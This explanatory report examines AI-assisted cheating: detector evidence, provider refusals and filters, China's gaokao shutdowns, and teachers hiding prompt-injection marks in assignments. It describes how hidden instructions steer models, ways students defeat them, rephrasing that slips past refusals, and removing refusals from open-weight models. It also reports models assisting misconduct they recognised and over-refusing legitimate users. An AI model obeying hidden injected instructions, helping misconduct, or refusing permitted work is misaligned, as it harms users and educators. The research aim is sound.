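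Whether a positive result is enough on its own depends on the school's standard of proof. Adelphi's code required a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. In the example of 1,000 essays, 97.5% of the flagged essays were machine-written when students left the text unedited, which easily meets that standard for the claim that a chatbot was involved. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is much harder to claim, because one flagged student in 40 is innocent. Where few students cheat and those who do edit heavily, a flag may not meet even the preponderance standard. Washington State avoids the problem by requiring other evidence besides an AI detector's result.

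A watermark result is also harder for an accused student to contest than a classifier's score. Newby's parents could challenge Turnitin's score with results from other products, but nobody can test for Claude's watermark without Anthropic's key. Earp reports the concern that such systems give AI companies too much power over authorship disputes, and that disinterested parties should settle them. A university that relies on a company's detector could at least obtain the score and the false positive rate, and give both to the student before the hearing.

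## Can a chatbot recognise assessed work and refuse to do it?

If a chatbot refused to write the essay, the school would not have to argue over a detector score. Providers know how to build refusals, since chatbots already refuse other requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons. Coursework is harder because the text is harmless in itself, and an essay on the unconscious mind becomes a problem only when a student hands it in against the rules.

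### Where a provider can put a guardrail

A provider can train the model to refuse, run a separate filter alongside it, or change the product through which students use it.

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many sample requests with good and bad answers and adjusting its parameters until it is likely to decline the requests they want to stop. The model still generates a refusal token by token, with the same random sampling it uses for an essay, so a request it refuses once may succeed on a second try or in slightly different words. Because the refusal behaviour is part of the model, it also affects apps that use the model through the API, though anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove it with further training.

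A content filter scores requests or answers and blocks those above a cut-off. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes filters that stop a request before or during the answer from those that check the answer afterwards. Users may not notice whether a filter or the model refused their request. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the model itself declined another 6.2%, so the filter caused nearly three quarters of the mistaken refusals. A provider can change a filter without retraining the model, and can apply it only to certain users or at certain times.

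A developer or school can tell the model to give hints instead of solutions by putting a system prompt, a block of text that users normally don't see, ahead of the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes an example in which a developer sets up the model as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student. If the student's instructions conflict with the developer's, the developer's take precedence. But the system prompt applies only inside that developer's product.

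### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "academic dishonesty" but do not define it. Users who break the rules may lose access. The current version took effect on 20 November.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". An older version instead barred plagiarism and "other forms of academic dishonesty". The current wording fits schools better because it makes the rule depend on what the teacher allowed. So if two students ask Claude for the same essay, one may break the rule while the other does not.

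Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule on academic work. The closest rule prohibits claiming that a person alone created generated content "in order to deceive". A student who signs a declaration of original work and hands in an essay from Gemini would probably break that rule. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, but coursework doesn't seem to be a priority. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content as examples of what the automated scans for the Gemini API look for.

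These policies tell users what they may do with the models, but do not necessarily make a model refuse. In an example OpenAI gave in 2024, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods. The ideal response lists them, even though a thief could ask the same question, because OpenAI regards any abuse of the answer as human misuse, which it can punish by acting against the user's account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, puts "maximizing helpfulness and freedom" for users first among its general principles. A model that follows this approach would presumably write the psychology essay and leave the student responsible for how it was used.

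Such a policy is difficult to enforce because the dishonest act happens outside the chatbot. OpenAI can see that a user asked for 1,500 words on Freud, but it normally can't see whether the user uploaded them to a university website the next day, or what the assignment allowed.

### Do models refuse in practice?

No published test appears to measure how often the main chatbots refuse to do coursework, but students' use of them suggests that refusals are not much of an obstacle. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a study of 70 undergraduates, 20% of whom relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students who showed clear signs of AI use denied it, so surveys may understate the practice. DhiWise's *What Makes Anthropic Academy a Pioneer in AI Instruction*, a company blog post, mentions students who got Claude to answer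 multiple-choice questions on machine learning or to reword essays so that plagiarism software would miss them. Some of the multiple-choice questions may have been for practice, but the rewording requests are harder to excuse.

The closest controlled evidence concerns research misconduct. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) uses 270 research situations, each written in five versions. Four versions ask for improper help, in wording that ranges from open to very discreet, and one asks for legitimate help with the same work. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all 1,350 requests. They asked each model whether fulfilling the request would be misconduct, and separately told it to carry out the request.

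The models classified 91% of the most discreet requests as misconduct but refused only about a third. In about 60% of all responses to these requests, a model helped with something it had classified as misconduct when asked, so failure to recognise misconduct can explain only about one in ten of the improper answers. But the models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of all the improper requests it recognised, not just the most discreet ones, while GPT-4o, a much older model, helped with 72.5%.

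The models also judged about a quarter of the legitimate requests to be misconduct, so if they refused everything they considered improper, they would turn away many honest users. The results still seem encouraging for guardrails, because training a model to act on what it recognises should be easier than teaching it to recognise misconduct.

Meguimtsop and Acuna tested two gentler remedies. One system prompt told the model to assess the request before answering, and the other reminded it of the principles of responsible research. The table applies their rates to a hypothetical 1,000 requests, 100 of them improper.

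| What the model does | Improper requests refused (of 100) | Legitimate requests refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without extra instructions | 58 | 18 |
| Answers after a reminder of the principles | 86 | 36 |
| Assesses the request, then answers | 87 | 54 |
| Refuses whatever it judges improper when asked | 92 | about 225 |

The reminder works nearly as well as the assessment and leads the chatbot to refuse fewer honest users. Either would be an easy improvement for a provider to make. Wrongful refusals might be rarer in ordinary use, since the test drew its legitimate requests from the same delicate situations as the improper ones.

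Wording also affected refusals, which rose from 52% to 88% when the researchers turned instructions into questions about whether something was acceptable. A student who asks whether it is all right to have an essay written may therefore be refused, but can then tell the chatbot to write it and may get the essay.

Models are less likely to help when a user openly asks to get round a rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 models on requests to evade many kinds of rules. In the control cases, where the rule had no special defect, 16 models helped at most 5.3% of the time. Grok-4 was the main exception, at 33.5%. A student who writes "my professor has banned AI, so make this undetectable" might therefore meet resistance from most models. But models also often failed to help when breaking the rule was justified. GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode helped in 4.5% of those cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in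 29.1%. A student with a disability who has permission to use a chatbot despite a general ban could therefore be refused too.

A future test on coursework would have to count refusals carefully. Some researchers search for opening phrases like "I can't help", but *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that this method overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, giving 32.8% when the judged rate was 20.9%, because the model often begins with a refusal and then answers. The method understated Claude Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model declines more conversationally. Coursework responses would be even harder to judge, since one that declines to write the essay but supplies a paragraph-by-paragraph plan is not clearly a refusal or an answer.

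### One prompt from three people

Requests for research misconduct usually contain some sign of what is wrong, such as data to invent or a result to hide, but an essay question may not. Suppose that a student who plans to cheat, a lecturer drafting a model answer and a retired engineer curious about Freud all send a chatbot Lancaster's psychology prompt, word for word. If the chatbot has nothing else to go on, it is equally likely to refuse each of them, so a rule that stops 90% of the students who send this prompt will also stop 90% of the lecturers and retired engineers. More capable models don't solve this, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the three people.

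The harm from refusing every prompt that looks like assessed work depends on how many of the senders are cheating. If 60 of every 100 are, the rule frustrates 40 people with a good reason to ask, and that number rises to 80 if only 20 are cheating. Even among students, many have permission to use a chatbot for part of the work, and some are practising on old questions before an exam.

A provider would also lose customers by refusing. OpenAI feared in 2023 that some users would leave over a watermark they couldn't see, and a refusal is much more noticeable.

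### What context can add

Providers often have more than the question to judge from, because many students paste the whole assignment sheet, including the deadline, the number of marks and the rule against AI. Suppose that 30 of the 60 cheating students do this, along with four of the 40 other people, such as lecturers checking their own question. A chatbot that refuses only when the prompt includes an assignment sheet would stop half of the cheating students and a tenth of the others, which is a much better trade-off than refusing everyone.

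But it would be unlikely to last, because students who get a refusal can delete the deadline and try again, and their classmates would soon hear about this. If only five of the 60 still paste the sheet the following term, the rule stops five students and perhaps the same four honest users. A refusal that quotes the assignment's ban might still help students who were unsure of the rules by reminding them of it.

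An account provided by the school is harder for a student to disguise. Under OpenAI's *Education terms*, a teacher's school account is separate from their personal one, and the school can take control of it. A provider could therefore give the lecturer a model answer and refuse the same request from a student account. This would not affect the retired engineer, who has an ordinary account.

But knowing that a user is a student doesn't reveal what the assignment allows. The University of Southern California's *Generative AI and ChatGPT Edu* tells students that having the university version of ChatGPT does not change the university's policy, and leaves each instructor free to set rules for a course. The same student might be allowed to generate code for a statistics module but not for a programming module. For the university account to be useful as a guardrail, somebody would have to enter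 each course's rules and keep them up to date. Even then, the student could log out and use a personal account.

A chatbot built for one course can have much more information about the work it is asked to do. *Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes PeteChat, a tutor for programming courses at Purdue University in Indiana. It runs on the university's own computers, retrieves course material and has controls for lecturers. It is meant to give hints before answers.

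Before adding the guardrails, the developers studied 284 messages from 31 conversations in a Python course. Of the 142 messages that students wrote, 7% sought a direct answer and 13.4% tested what the system would do. In conversations about homework, 22% (11 of 50 messages) tested its limits. The chatbot sometimes supplied a full solution. These are small numbers from one course, but they show that students test a tutor's limits even when it has few. Li and colleagues have not yet published results for the version with guardrails, so its effect on what students hand in is unknown.

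### An experiment with a guardrailed tutor

The best-known evidence on guardrails in education comes from a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave maths students there different tools and then tested them without any. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in grades nine to eleven, across about 50 classrooms, in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the course. They randomly assigned students to three groups. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat window connected to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers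 and was instructed to guide students with hints. The control group had only its textbook and notes.

| Group | Practice score, compared with the control group | Later exam score, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (ordinary chatbot) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (chatbot with guardrails) | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the control group's average. If the control group had averaged 30 points out of 100 in practice, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 and the GPT Tutor group about 68. If the control group had then averaged 60 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

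Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and learned less, and that the safeguards largely prevented this. Because students were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a tool's design affects learning. But students who used the guardrailed tutor did no better in the exam than those who had no chatbot. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. They might therefore not notice if they had learned less.

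The experiment was not designed to test whether guardrails prevent cheating. The researchers decided which tool each group would use in the practice sessions, whereas a student at home who wants an answer and gets a hint can open another chatbot. The tutor also had teachers' input on the material, so its task was much easier than that of a general chatbot, which must work out whether a stranger's question is homework.

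The practice scores suggest a new problem for assessment. Students with the guardrailed tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, then did no better than that group in the exam. If a teacher had graded the practice work, the marks would have exaggerated what these students could do alone, and by more than the GPT Base group's marks would have. A tutor that never gives away an answer can still help a student through every step of an assignment. The mark then no longer measures unaided work, whether or not the rules count that help as cheating.

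### Study modes that students can switch off

The large providers have built similar ideas into widely available products. Claude has a learning mode, and Claude for Education asks questions by default instead of answering directly, according to DhiWise. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini the following month. These modes lead students through a problem step by step and check their understanding.

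In an ordinary account, the student chooses whether to use such a mode. It can help a student who wants to learn but is tempted to take a short cut, but it does not stop one who has already decided to hand in a generated essay. Bastani and colleagues measured the benefits of a tool assigned to a whole group, so those benefits may not carry over to a mode that the keenest students choose for themselves.

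Students may not use the hints a chatbot gives them. In PeteChat's early conversations, Li and colleagues found no messages in which students used a hint and only two in which they reflected on their own performance. The chatbot had not yet been redesigned to encourage either habit, so this is weak evidence about how students would use a proper study mode. It does suggest that students working on homework under pressure won't use a chatbot as a tutor on their own initiative.

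A school can make the tutoring mode the only one available in the accounts it provides. That would keep the school from supplying a means of cheating, which may be worth doing for its own sake. Its effect on cheating would depend on how many students switched to personal accounts.

### Switching off answers during an exam

Chinese companies have instead tried guardrails that depend on the time. The gaokao, China's national college entrance exam, is held over several days each June and often decides which university a student can attend. About 13.4 million students were taking it in 2025 (Ding, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, 2025), and 12.9 million registered in 2026 (Xinhua, *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats*, 2026).

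In June 2025, several of the most popular chatbots stopped answering photographed questions during exam hours. Some stopped processing images altogether. Moonshot's Kimi rejected every image with a message about exam fairness, and Tencent's Yuanbao also suspended photo recognition. Others blocked only exam questions. ByteDance's Doubao still identified landscape photographs but rejected exam questions as not complying with its rules. Alibaba's Tongyi and Quark apps also continued to recognise other pictures, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). Blocking all images avoids having to judge what a picture shows, but it also blocks unrelated uses, such as identifying a plant.

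The companies repeated the restriction in 2026. On the morning of 7 June, reporters for Southern Metropolis Daily (2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*) sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper from outside an exam site in Shenzhen. On an iPhone, it replied that the function was closed for fairness and would return after each session. On a Huawei phone, it said only that the image was unsuitable and the upload had failed. Once the exam had begun, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same screenshot. Since it showed a mock paper, the apps were evidently blocking anything that looked like an exam question, without needing to match it to the real paper.

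Blocking photographed exam questions for a few hours avoids much of the recognition problem, because such questions are unusually suspicious during that time and anyone with an honest reason to ask can wait until the afternoon. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that everyday questions still worked, although homework apps for younger pupils also restricted their answers. A year-round block would interfere with far more legitimate study. Xinhua describes a Tianjin pupil who photographs the questions she got wrong and has an AI tool explain them, which is the sort of revision a teacher would encourage.

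Cooperation between rivals matters as much as the timing. A candidate refused by Doubao could not turn to Qwen, Yuanbao or DeepSeek instead, so no company lost users to a competitor whose chatbot would answer. The arrangement was not entirely uniform, though. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 Baidu said it had received no notice to restrict its Wenxin model during the exam, and that a representative of iFlytek had no definite information but expected large models to have limits.

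It is unclear how much cheating the block prevented. The rules already treat bringing a phone or smart watch into the exam room as cheating, even if it is switched off, and the authorities use signal jammers and surveillance systems. Some Chinese internet users therefore asked why the block was needed. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor quoted by Shan, argued that AI tools could magnify even the smallest loophole in an exam's organisation. Both points are reasonable, since the block is an easy second barrier to add against candidates who get a device past the first one, but it would have achieved little without the supervised room.

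Take-home essays have no such window, because students may have three weeks to write them and deadlines differ between universities. China's education ministry said in 2025 that students should not use AI-generated content as answers in homework or tests, Ding reports, but the companies' shutdown covered only the exam period. A provider could perhaps arrange a similar shutdown for an online test that thousands of students take at the same hour, if it knew the time and its competitors joined in.

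### Agents that take the quiz themselves

With an ordinary chatbot, a student still has to copy the question and the answer. A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages and operates them by clicking and typing, so a student can simply ask it to open a course website and complete a quiz. This makes assessed work easier to recognise, because the agent reads the quiz page itself, which may include the word "quiz", a time limit and a statement that students must work alone.

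*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested how commercial agents handle online surveys that only people are supposed to answer, a situation comparable to assessed work. In each of 270 attempts, the researchers either just asked the agent to fill out the survey, gave it an opinion to express, or told it to finish "naturally without being detected".

Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 trials because the survey's consent form required authentic human responses. Perplexity's agent completed the baseline survey in seven of 30 attempts, but each time it ticked the answer that it could not guarantee that it would not use AI. The other 23 attempts may not all have been refusals, since agents can also get stuck on a form.

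Gemini's result shows that a model can recognise and obey a rule on the page, even if the user asks it to avoid detection. It doesn't show that Gemini would refuse to complete a university quiz. The consent form made it unusually plain that a survey is worthless if a machine fills it in, whereas many quiz pages contain no such statement and some teachers allow AI. If a quiz began with a similar declaration, it would help the teacher if the agent ticked the box honestly, as Perplexity did, but the student could tick it personally and let the agent do the rest.

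Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do in browsers and other connected systems, and forbids them to get round the guardrails or terms of other platforms. As with essays, these rules set out what the student may do but don't stop the agent. Companies that run course websites also find it hard to block the agent, because it works from the student's own browser and login, so its clicks can look much like the student's.

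Proctoring software, which supervises a test remotely, can restrict what else a student does on the computer. *BLADE* (2026), a study of a course assistant, ran its quizzes under Honorlock, which it says blocks ChatGPT and any other browser window or tab that isn't permitted. That would stop a student from copying questions into a chatbot on the same computer. But blocking other tabs may not be enough to stop an agent built into the browser, which can work in the quiz tab, and it has no effect on a chatbot used on a phone.

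Without such software, protecting a quiz depends on the student's chosen agent refusing to complete it. The Gemini trials suggest that the text on the page can influence whether it refuses, and the teacher, unlike the provider, controls that text.

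## Can teachers mark the assignment instead of relying on the provider?

Teachers can mark an assignment without changing how it looks to students by adding hidden signals, such as white text, tiny text or characters that no font displays. A student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot, or uploads the file, also passes on the hidden signals, and the model may treat them as part of the request.

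Josh McCrain, a professor at the University of Utah, added a line in one-point type to an essay question, asking for a reference to Batman. About half of the papers mentioned Batman, according to Laptop Mag's *OpenAI has anti-cheating technology ready to launch, so why won't it?*, citing the Wall Street Journal. At Alcorn State University in Mississippi, the historian Jason Gibson hid the word "Madagascar" in a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution. AfroTech reports that 32 of the 35 students in two summer classes failed part of the exam as a result.

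These counts leave out students who noticed the odd word and deleted it, or who never gave the chatbot the original text, so more students may have used AI. The counts still suggest that many students hand in a chatbot's answer without reading it closely.

### Blocking and tracing

Teachers can hide signals in an assignment to block a model or trace its use. Blocking makes the model decline or return something useless, so the teacher doesn't have to accuse anyone afterwards, but the student sees at once that something is wrong and can look for a way around it. Tracing lets the model answer but leaves a recognisable sign in the text, and it works only if the student doesn't notice the sign.

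Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *IntegrityShield*, describe a system from Arizona State University, first released in January, that attempts both on exams in PDF form. It works in five steps:

1. The teacher uploads the exam and the answer key.
2. A language model picks a wrong option for each multiple-choice or true/false question, and a few key phrases for each longer one.
3. The software hides cues for these answers in the file, leaving the visible page unchanged.
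4. It tries the marked file on several chatbots and shows the teacher the results.
5. After the exam, it compares students' answers with the chosen options and phrases, which serve as the signature.

The researchers tested 30 exams on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exams blocked | Exams for which the model gave no usable answers | 91–94% |
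| Signatures recovered | Questions answered with the chosen wrong option or, in another model's judgement, the chosen phrases | 89–93% |
| Accuracy | Correct answers on the original exams, then on the marked ones | 94–97%, then 3–8% |

The researchers uploaded the exams themselves, so no students took part. The first two rates can't describe the same answers, since a model that returns nothing usable leaves no signature. If the second rate covers only exams that the model answered, it is based on two or three exams per model.

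Honest mistakes can match a signature too. A student who gets four of 20 four-option questions wrong, choosing at random among the wrong options, would match one or two signatures, while a chatbot would match about 18. Honest students will match more often if the signature answer reflects a common misunderstanding, and on a true/false question every honest mistake matches.

### Hiding a different question

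In *DoPE* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the same group hides an altered version of each question. For example, students might see "Which organ produces insulin?" while the model reads "Which organ stores bile?" Both questions have the same answer options, so the model correctly answers the hidden question with "gallbladder", which is wrong for the question students see.

This much larger test used 1,826 exams, formatted as PDFs and web pages, and two models each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The strongest version left the models without a usable answer in 96.3% of attempts. When used for tracing, the full system detected 91.4% of AI-assisted submissions, with a false positive rate of 8.7%. If 30 students in a class of 100 copied from a chatbot, the system would flag about 27 of them and about six honest students, so nearly one in five flagged students would be innocent. Shekhar and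 colleagues therefore reject automatic penalties and want a person to review every flag.

Simple hidden text blocked only 4–7% of exams in the IntegrityShield test but 63% in the DoPE test. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which the figures were 6% and about 65%. The wording and placement of the hidden instruction probably matter a great deal, so teachers who write their own can't assume they will get either result.

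### Patterns that run through the whole answer

A reference to Batman is easy to spot. In-context watermarking instead uses an instruction in the prompt to have the model spread a pattern over the whole answer. Unlike a provider's watermark, it doesn't change how tokens are randomly drawn and relies on the model to follow the instruction.

*In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four such patterns by hiding the instructions in research papers and asking two OpenAI models to review the papers, as a dishonest peer reviewer might. The detection rates are at a 1% false positive rate.

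| Instruction to the model | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Put an invisible character after every word | 71% | 100% |
| Prefer words that begin with certain letters | 0.6% | 91% |
| Prefer words from a given list | 5% | 97% |
| Start successive sentences with the letters of a secret string | 0.2% | 98% |

The weaker model mostly failed to follow the three harder instructions. Inserting invisible characters was the easiest for it, but those characters disappear when somebody rewords the text. The other patterns often survived paraphrasing, at least when o3-mini wrote the answers and the prompt gave the instruction openly.

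The detector for preferred letters uses the same formula as the detector for a green list. Suppose 30% of ordinary words begin with the chosen letters. A 300-word essay should contain about 90 such words, with a standard deviation of 7.9. If a model raises the share to 45%, the essay contains 135, which gives a z of 5.7.

However, the false positive rate is harder to calculate than for a provider's watermark. A green list changes with the preceding text, whereas the preferred letters stay the same throughout. If S is one of them, an essay on Shakespeare's sonnets that a student wrote unaided could score well above chance. A teacher would need to test the detector on human essays on the same question.

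Random phrases avoid much of this problem. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in every paper it sent to reviewers. The organisers drew two phrases for each paper at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and told the model to include both (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). If an honest review contained 20 phrases from the dictionary, the chance that the two drawn phrases were among them would be about one in 75 million. Because the draw was random, this holds whatever the reviewer's style. McCrain chose Batman himself, so we can't calculate the chance of a coincidence in his test, though one seems unlikely in most essays.

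The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each one, partly to exclude reviews that merely mentioned the hidden text. A teacher would need to do the same, and even a genuine match shows only that a model read the marked file. A student who uploaded the assignment with a finished draft for permitted proofreading could end up with the sign in the essay.

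### Does it work with open-weight models?

A marked assignment doesn't depend on the provider adding a watermark, because the teacher hides an instruction to the model in the question. In principle, this works on any model that reads and follows the hidden text, including one the student has downloaded.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tested this approach with a free tool that adds invisible characters to a question. The characters spell out an instruction for a language model to begin its answer with a reminder about honest work and end it with a fixed code. They gave each model four assignments, three times each.

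| Model | Did the code appear in the answer? |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 to 4, Gemini 1.5 to 3, GPT-4, Grok 4 Fast | In all 12 trials |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | In all 12 trials |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 (open-weight) | In fewer than half |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout (open-weight) | Never |
| GPT-5 | Never |

With only 12 trials, a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. The failures have different causes. The Llama models never receive the invisible characters in a readable form, and OpenAI appears to remove them before they reach GPT-5. Qwen2.5-72B reads the instruction but doesn't follow it.

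Patterns that run through the whole answer are harder for open-weight models. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, six of them open-weight, on three kinds of pattern. They put the instructions openly in the prompt, which should make them easier to follow than if the models had to find them in a document. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99% of answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro when sentences had to spell out a string, but only 25% from the small Qwen3-14B. When the models had to prefer certain initial letters, it caught at most 28% of answers from any open-weight model.

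Some commercial models, by contrast, overdid the watermark. The detector caught every answer from Gemini 3 Pro in the initial-letter test, but the writing became so unnatural that a teacher might have noticed it without a detector.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained two open-weight models to follow these instructions, which raised their average detection rates from 10% and 34% to 97%. This shows that small models can learn to follow them. The training helps a teacher only if students use models that have had it, and a student who wants to cheat has no reason to choose one.

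Researchers have partly tested the claim about open-weight models, with mixed results. Aiersilan and colleagues reached these models through an online service, and the IntegrityShield and DoPE tests used only commercial models. No published test appears to cover models that students download and run on their own computers, or models altered not to refuse requests. A model altered this way might still follow a hidden instruction.

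### Models that learn to ignore the mark

Liu, Zhao and colleagues expected the technique to improve as models got better at following instructions. But this ability also exposes models to prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in web pages and documents to manipulate AI assistants. A model can't easily tell a teacher's hidden instruction from an attacker's, so providers have good reason to make their models ignore both.

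Some models already don't follow instructions hidden in an assignment. In tests by Aiersilan and colleagues in August, GPT-5.6 Sol gave no sign of the hidden instruction. Claude Opus 5 read it, declined to follow it, and told the user what it was. Telling the user reveals the trap to the student, though a teacher might welcome a model's refusal to follow a stranger's commands in other settings. Other models may ignore an instruction silently. *Prompting Science Report 5* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden instructions in documents that models had to grade, and found that models which resisted the instructions almost never mentioned them.

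A mark that worked in September may therefore fail in January without the teacher changing anything. Aiersilan and colleagues recommend retesting the mark before each use, on the chatbots students are likely to have.

### Questions that arrive without the mark

Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that retyping a question removes all of DoPE's hidden layers, because the model then receives only the visible words. They timed 15 people on 20 questions and found that retyping took about 18 minutes per exam. That might deter a student who wants a finished exam in seconds, but retyping a single essay question is little trouble.

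Photographs are a more serious problem because they take no such effort. The hidden layers lose much of their effect when a model works from an image of the page. Arizona State University's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026), an article about tools from the university's own researchers, calls taking a photo the easiest way to cheat on a college exam. Schools therefore can't use the high blocking rates for uploaded files to estimate how many students a marked exam would stop.

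### Students who hear the hidden text

Screen readers, which turn text into speech for blind students and others, don't announce a font's size or colour by default. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* warns that screen reader users can't tell hidden instructions from real ones. Students who set their own fonts and colours may also see the hidden text. Any of these students could write about Batman, believing the assignment required it.

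An altered question could do more harm. If a screen reader takes its text from the layer that DoPE changes, a blind student may hear the wrong question, answer it correctly, lose the mark and match the signature for cheating. Shekhar and colleagues say they designed DoPE not to interfere with assistive technology, and recommend that teachers work with disability services. They tested whether people could notice the changes by asking 12 graduate students to tell altered documents from unaltered ones. The students did no better than chance, but this is little evidence of how the documents sound through a screen reader.

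The University of Oregon says that offering a clean copy on request doesn't solve the problem. Students would have to disclose a disability to get it, and some need a screen reader only during a flare-up, which may begin in the middle of a quiz. A plain instruction to add a harmless phrase is less risky than a false question, since a student who hears it can at least ask about it. It also does less damage when a teacher allows AI for study, because a false question could make the chatbot explain the wrong topic. Aiersilan and colleagues advise against hidden instructions that produce wrong answers.

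### Secret or announced?

Hidden instructions can mislead sighted people too. Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, used them in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, found the hidden text when he converted a paper into a Word document, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions to influence the review.

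Auer also objects that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Watkins makes a similar argument about teaching in *Deceptive Assessment Has No Place in Education*, and wants teachers to discuss their position on AI with students instead of trying to trick them. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of AI-written reviews. But ICML penalized only reviewers who had accepted a ban on language models when a more permissive option was available. Students rarely get that choice, so reviewers' support is weak evidence that a class would consider the practice fair.

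Announcing the marks would meet part of the objection, and DoPE's developers recommend telling students that an exam file may contain them. But a warning also helps students defeat the marks. Aiersilan and colleagues used Grok 4.5 and two Gemini models to test several short precautions that a suspicious student might take. The code appeared in all 18 answers without a precaution, but in only four of 69 when the simulated student suspected a hidden instruction. On the smaller Gemini model, even an ordinary request from an unsuspecting student could remove the code.

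They still recommend announcing that submissions may be checked, without describing the mechanism, because they expect deterrence to matter more than catching individual students, though they didn't test this in a classroom. ICML's experience suggests that publicity doesn't make the marks useless, since its method was public for almost the entire review period and still caught 506 people. The organisers acknowledge that it may have caught only the most careless, and it isn't known how many people knew about the marks and avoided them.

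## Why are open and unfiltered models said to defeat both defences, and is the argument sound?

A student who wants to avoid one chatbot's watermark or refusals can use a different model. Willison raised this objection in 2024, when OpenAI was holding back its watermark, and was thinking of rival companies. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, applied it to open-weight models. They warned that people could use these to get round any watermarked service, as long as the models kept improving. The argument runs as follows:

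1. Some models that are good enough for coursework add no watermark and don't refuse to do it.
2. Students can get these models easily and cheaply.
3. Students who want to cheat will switch to them.
4. Watermarks and refusals in other models therefore prevent little cheating.

Willison's version of the argument is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2024. Claude and Gemini now watermark their text everywhere, and ChatGPT has begun to do so in the EU, so a student there gains little by switching between them. The open-weight version is harder to rebut, because a developer cannot control a model once someone has downloaded it.

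### Who controls the random draw

An open-weight model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A separate program loads the file, runs the model and randomly draws each token. The usual watermarks work by influencing that draw.

When a student uses Claude, Anthropic's computers draw each token and the student receives only the finished text. With a downloaded model, the student's own computer draws the tokens. Ordinary software does this without adding a watermark, so the student has nothing to remove. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a user may therefore produce unmarked text without intending to. A developer could supply watermarking software with the model, but the user would have to choose to run it.

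Refusals come from the weights themselves, so they do survive the download, but further training can remove them.

### Are the models good enough, and what do they cost?

Puccetti wrote in January 2026 that closed models were still the best, but that companies and universities had released several open-weight models with comparable performance. In July, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) described open models as close to the state of the art. These are general judgements from work on watermarking, and neither is based on grading essays.

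But most coursework doesn't require the best model. The chatbot that Lancaster tried in December 2022 could already write a short psychology essay and a small program, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable. A student who only wants to pass has many of these to choose from, though one who wants a top mark on a final-year project might notice the difference between an open-weight model and the best closed one.

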